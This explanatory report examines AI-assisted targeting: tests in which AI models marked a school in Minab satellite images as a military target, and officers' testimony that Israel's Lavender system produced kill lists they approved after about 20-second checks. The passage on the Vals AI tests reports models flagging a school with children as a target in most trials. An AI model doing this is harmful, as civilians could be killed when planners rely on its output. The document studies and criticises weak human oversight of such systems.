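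Vals AI, a research company, has since tested the claim by giving current AI models satellite images of Minab from 2024 and 2025, one of which showed a playground with children, and asking them to mark or rank military targets. The Albanian news report *Sistemet e inteligjencës artificiale do të godisnin shkollat, mjekët ndihmës dhe civilët* (Albeu) says that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 marked the school building in 69% of the standard trials. Results varied widely between developers.

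This is good evidence that a capable model with recent pictures would not automatically have recognised a school. It is weaker evidence about how a purpose-built check would perform, because asking a model for military targets beside a real military compound encourages it to find some. A check would look for signs of civilian use, and the same model might do better at that.

Users would need to handle such a check carefully. If it flagged 95% of civilian sites and wrongly flagged 5% of military ones, a list of 1,000 targets containing one school would produce about 50 false alarms and, most likely, one correct warning. Reviewing them all at 20 minutes each would take about 17 hours, which a small team could manage in a day. But after 30 false alarms a reviewer might well start dismissing them quickly. Planners could also take the lack of a flag on the other 950 or so targets as proof that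 someone had checked them.

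## Testimony of Israeli intelligence officers about machine-generated target lists

Israeli intelligence officers say that in Gaza they approved names chosen by software, knowing that about one in ten was wrong. At Minab, by contrast, American planners probably trusted a database entry that a person had made years earlier. Yuval Abraham, an Israeli journalist, published the officers' accounts on 3 April 2024 in +972 Magazine and its Hebrew sister site, Local Call. He spoke to six officers, all anonymous, who had served in the war that followed Hamas's attack of 7 October 2023 and had worked directly with AI that generated targets. Fortune (2024) reports that +972 also shared the accounts with The Guardian.

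### What the officers described

The system, called Lavender, scored people in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be militants. In +972 Magazine's *PODCAST TRANSCRIPT*, an interview from late 2025, Abraham says the army chose a threshold and treated everyone who scored above it as a member of the military wing of Hamas or of Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group. The developers trained Lavender on data about known militants, but according to Fortune that data also included some civil defence workers, who do rescue work. A model trained this way could learn to treat a rescue worker's calls and movements as signs of membership in an armed group.

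Before the army approved wide use of Lavender, intelligence staff checked several hundred randomly chosen names by hand, according to the original article, archived in the AI Incident Database. They judged about 90% of the names correct, a figure Ynetnews also gives. From then on, officers were to treat a name from Lavender as an order. An extract in Longreads (2024) adds that they did not have to find out why the software had chosen someone or examine the raw intelligence. They also knew that it sometimes marked people with only a loose connection to militants, or none.

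Few intelligence units are known to have measured a tool's error rate like this, but the figure is less certain than it appears. The checkers presumably relied on the army's own intelligence about each person, which could itself be wrong. If they checked 300 names, a result of 90% would fit a true rate anywhere between about 87% and 93%. UPI (2024), citing The Guardian, reports that the database identified 37,000 alleged Hamas targets. At those rates, between about 2,500 and 5,000 of them would be wrong. The result also applies only to the threshold in force at the time. A lower threshold would add names and probably raise the share of wrong ones.

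One of the officers, whom Abraham calls B., said in testimony quoted by Common Dreams that he and his colleagues at first checked the machine's output for mistakes, but later checked only whether the person's voice was male. He said he spent about 20 seconds on each target and approved dozens a day, and he called himself a "stamp of approval".

Checking for a man's voice catches very few errors, because a male teacher who shares a militant's name would always pass. If Lavender produces 1,000 names, 100 of them wrong, and ten of the wrong names belong to women, the check removes those ten and leaves 90 wrong names among 990. The error rate falls from 10% to 9.1%. If half of the wrong names belonged to women, it would fall to 5.3%. The smaller improvement seems more likely, because software trained mostly on men will mostly pick men.

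If a name on the list was wrong, many other people could die too. An officer called A. told Abraham that the army bombed suspects in their homes "without hesitation, as a first option". The Conversation notes that another system, Where's Daddy?, alerted the military when a marked person returned home, often to their family. Abraham says officers could accept up to 20 civilian deaths for one junior militant.

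### The Israeli military's reply

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) published its written reply to questions from The Guardian. It says that it does not use an AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist. It calls the "system" in the questions "simply a database" that cross-references intelligence sources to give analysts up-to-date information on members of terrorist organisations, and says this is not a list of confirmed operatives whom it may attack. According to the IDF, its directives require analysts to examine each target independently and verify that it meets the definitions in international law and its own further restrictions.

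The rest of the IDF's reply concerns strikes. It says that Hamas deliberately operates among civilians, and that the IDF assesses each target individually for expected military advantage and civilian harm, without blanket approvals. The IDF says it does not strike when it expects the harm to be excessive, which commanders judge on what they know beforehand. It says that most of its munitions are precision-guided and that the unguided ones are standard in developed militaries. It also says it investigates exceptional incidents, and it "outright rejects" the claim of any policy to kill tens of thousands of people in their homes. An IDF spokesman, Nadav Shoshani, publicly defended Lavender a few days after the article appeared.

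Much of the reply describes what the directives require, whereas the officers described what they did. Both accounts could be true if commanders relaxed the checks without rewriting the directives. *Expedient or Reckless?* (Opinio Juris, 2024), a legal analysis, finds the two accounts partly compatible and asks what vetting followed the machine's initial output. The reply gives no figures that would help answer this, such as how long analysts spent on each name or how many they rejected.

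The officers and the military contradict each other on whether the software made predictions, and the later evidence favours the officers. In April 2025 The New York Times described Lavender as a machine-learning algorithm, trained on confirmed Hamas members and meant to predict who else belonged to the group, according to a partisan repost, Al Ahed's *NYT* (2025). The military had also acknowledged in November 2023 that it used "automatic tools to produce targets at a fast pace", according to an article stored in the AI Incident Database. That statement does not mention Lavender and could equally refer to the Gospel, a system known mainly for finding buildings and other structures to bomb.

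### How AI changed the work of Israeli intelligence

The most detailed later account is *Israel Built An 'AI Factory' For War. It Unleashed It In Gaza* (Dwoskin, 2024), a Washington Post investigation that the NZ Herald republished. It draws on documents and on interviews with more than a dozen people familiar with the systems, three of whom confirmed that Lavender scored people. A score could rise if someone was in a WhatsApp group with a known militant, appeared in Hamas files, or often changed address and phone number. Once the war had driven many families from their homes, frequent changes of address would have become a much weaker sign of militancy, so the 90% figure could have gone out of date within weeks.

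Dwoskin's sources said that analysts used to need two pieces of human-derived intelligence to confirm a Lavender prediction. Two people said that the army cut this to one at the start of the war, and another said that at times the only requirement was that the target was male. "In the beginning of the war, they cut the work in half", this person said. The source thought that acceptable in wartime but objected that sometimes they then cut all of it. A soldier said that in the Gaza division some poorly trained soldiers attacked people without corroborating the prediction.

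This account is less uniform than Abraham's. Dwoskin reports that vetting a target from the Gospel or Lavender took between three minutes and five hours, so even the shortest check was nine times as long as B.'s. The range may include buildings, other units or a different phase of the war. In the podcast, Abraham says that for many months the only supervision of the names, apart from the limits on civilian casualties, was checking that the target was male. Dwoskin's sources say this was the case "sometimes" or "in some cases". The difference would affect any estimate of how many names went through unchecked.

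The investigation describes a real case of the missing AI labels that Hughes and colleagues discussed. Senior Israeli commanders received reports that did not show whether a finding came from an algorithm or from human sources. An analyst could open the underlying information with a double click, but one former senior official doubted that even the people preparing the reports knew the difference. A commander who wanted a second, human source before a strike could not have told whether he had one. An internal audit also found that some of the Arabic-language software failed to interpret key slang.

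The same lack of evidence affected estimates of who was in a building. Dwoskin's soldier described a program that divided the number of people in a district, counted from mobile phones near a cell tower, by the number who normally lived there, and showed a green light if the result was 25% or less. If 10,000 people normally live in a district and the tower detects 2,400 phones, the program shows 24% and a green light. But if only six in ten of the people still there have a working phone, because the others are children or have flat batteries, 4,000 people remain, or 40%. This omission error is built into the formula, and an officer who looked only at the light could not notice it. Human Rights Watch (2024) similarly found that four digital tools used in Gaza relied on faulty data and inexact approximations. In June 2025 +972 Magazine reported that the army was still using an algorithm it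 knew to be inaccurate to declare neighbourhoods empty.

Disagreement about AI had begun years before the war. Yossi Sariel, who took command of Unit 8200, the signals intelligence unit, in 2021, had written a book arguing that machines would "blast open" the "human bottleneck" in producing targets. Aviv Kohavi, a former chief of staff, said that analysts used to produce 50 targets a year in Gaza and that the machine generated 100 a day. Three of Dwoskin's sources said that under Sariel and other leaders, the unit cut Arabic specialists, hired engineers and removed several leaders it considered resistant to AI. By October 2023, about 60% of its staff worked in engineering and technology, twice the share of a decade earlier.

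Two former senior military leaders told her that this had weakened a "culture of warning", in which even junior analysts could take concerns straight to top commanders. One experienced analyst had found Hamas's plans for breaking through the border but could not get a meeting with the unit's commanders in time. The two leaders consider this shift a significant reason the attack surprised Israel.

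Their explanation is plausible, but it comes from people who had an interest in the dispute and knew how it ended. Commanders have also ignored junior analysts when no software was involved, as happened with the screeners' warnings in Uruzgan. If the leaders are right, the unit accepted wrong outputs and had also removed some of the people most likely to object to them. A laboratory study would not find this effect, because its participants can't lose their jobs or their access to a general.

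More recent tools could make independent checks harder still. +972 Magazine's March 2025 article *Israel developing ChatGPT-like tool that weaponizes surveillance of Palestinians* reports that Unit 8200 was training a language model on millions of intercepted conversations. An officer who asked such a model whether a man was a militant would get an answer drawn from the same kind of surveillance that had produced the man's score, and might mistake it for a second source.

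### Acceptance under orders

If the testimony is accurate, the officers relied heavily on a flawed machine output, but this fits the laboratory notion of automation bias poorly. Students in Skitka's experiments failed at their own task when they followed a wrong prompt, whereas B. knew that the list contained errors and was not required to find them. He carried out the check his superiors wanted, which was to listen for a man's voice, so a man listed by mistake would pass even when B. did the check properly.

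The officers' trust in Lavender also appears to have been close to its measured accuracy. They believed it was right about nine times in ten, as the sample had found. The dispute is over whether that is accurate enough, which depends on the use. An error rate of 10% could be acceptable for deciding whose file an analyst should read next. Using Lavender's output as the main ground for bombing a house with a family inside means accepting in advance that some of the targets will be the wrong people, and a commander can make that choice without any cognitive bias.

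A slightly longer check of each name would not have needed many more people, though commanders might argue that they had to choose between speed and care. Ynetnews quotes an officer who said, "They were always pressuring us, to provide more targets". Dwoskin reports that about 300 soldiers staffed the target factory around the clock early in the war. Ten minutes for each of the 37,000 names would have taken about 6,200 hours, or 21 hours per soldier. The real delay would have been longer, though probably days and not months, because not all 300 soldiers reviewed names and they had other targets to vet. Five hours for each name would have taken every soldier more than 50 shifts of 12 hours. The army could not have investigated everyone on the list thoroughly at that pace, but it could have spent much more than 20 seconds on each name.

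An investigator with access to the unit could look for several differences between ordered acceptance and automation bias:

| Evidence | Acceptance under orders | Automation bias |
|---|---|---|
| Length of checks | Falls across the unit when the rule changes | Falls gradually, and faster for some officers than others |
| A list compiled by people, under the same rule | Officers approve it just as quickly | Officers check it more carefully than the machine's list |
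| Return of the two-source rule, with enough time | Officers find and reject more wrong names | Officers look at the sources but still accept many wrong names |
| Contradicting evidence heard during the 20 seconds | Officers reject the name if the rules allow it | Officers explain the evidence away or fail to notice it |

The second comparison adapts the design of Horowitz and Kahn's survey. No single test is decisive. Officers might reject nothing because they fear a reprimand, which would look like bias in the fourth test. The unit's acceptance rate would not distinguish fear from bias, because it would be high in both cases.

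Both explanations can be true. The orders may have come first and the habit later, so that after months of quick approvals, officers would do no better with an hour for each name. Dwoskin's source, who accepted halving the checks but not dropping them entirely, seems to describe a rule that some soldiers then went beyond. The commanders might have been biased themselves, if the 90% result led them to ignore evidence that conditions in Gaza had changed, or they might have understood the risk and accepted it.

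Each explanation calls for a different remedy. Training officers to doubt the software would do little for those who already doubt it but have orders to proceed. Restoring the requirement for two human-derived sources would be much more likely to help if commanders also lowered the number of targets they demanded. The Patriot inquiries also blamed policy more than the crews, but those crews might have been under attack, whereas B. was reviewing a list and, by his account, his own side limited his time.

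### How much weight the testimony can bear

The wide coverage of the story is weak evidence that it is true, because these reports rest on the same six witnesses. The Conversation notes that The Guardian's report uses the same sources as +972's, and Fortune, Common Dreams, Longreads and Ynetnews were all relaying one or both. Dwoskin's investigation is the best candidate for independent confirmation, since it has more interviews, some documents and new details, such as the two-source rule. But because of anonymity, readers cannot tell whether any of her sources had also spoken to Abraham.

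Abraham said in the podcast that he finds most of his sources himself, through a chain of people who each introduce the next, and often talks to them for several hours. When he has only testimony for a claim, he looks for at least three sources and often four or five. This guards well against one person's invention but less well against errors that colleagues share, because people who introduce one another may have served in the same unit and heard the same rumours. For example, several officers might all have heard the 90% figure in one briefing.

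Abraham describes sources at two extremes. Some feel guilty about what they saw, and others see nothing wrong with it and are proud of their work. The second group makes the basic facts more believable, since an officer who approves of the system has little reason to invent a lack of checks. But almost everyone has an interest in how the causes are explained. An officer who approved the wrong name can share the blame by saying that he had orders, while the military can limit the scandal to individuals by pointing to directives that they ignored. Abraham has said that he wants to show that the killings reflect policy and not soldiers' mistakes, and he decides which parts of an interview to publish. The testimony is therefore stronger evidence of the 20-second reviews than of the reasons for them.

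Testimony from six officers who agreed to speak also can't show how common the practice was. They may have come from the units with the worst habits, or officers with worse things to tell may have kept quiet. Describing military technology without government approval is a crime in Israel, which gives sources a strong reason to stay anonymous and others a strong reason not to speak. The military censor reviews such articles before publication and can delete passages. +972 may not disclose what the censor removed, so readers can't tell whether a missing detail, such as the threshold, was unknown to the officers or deleted. The censor's approval also does not mean that the military has confirmed an article.

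Some evidence does not depend on officers' memories. Human Rights Watch used data that the military had apparently posted online by mistake. An Associated Press investigation carried by Fortune (2025), based partly on internal company information, found that the military's use of Microsoft and OpenAI models in March 2024 was nearly 200 times higher than in the week before 7 October. This confirms a very large increase in AI use but not what anyone did with the results.

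In August 2025 +972 reported that a classified Israeli database listed about 8,900 militants killed, which implied that at least 83% of the dead in Gaza were civilians. That percentage does not show how accurate Lavender was. If officers could accept up to 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant, most of the dead could be civilians even if the target list had no errors. The database records whom the military believed to be militants, so if some of those identifications came from Lavender, the count would include its errors.

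RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* concludes that the evidence points to a concern with speed over accuracy, but that outsiders cannot fully verify the claims without access to the military's systems. Even a log of approvals would not show who decided that hearing a man's voice was enough to approve a target. To establish that, an inquiry would need the orders officers received and the results of the sample check.
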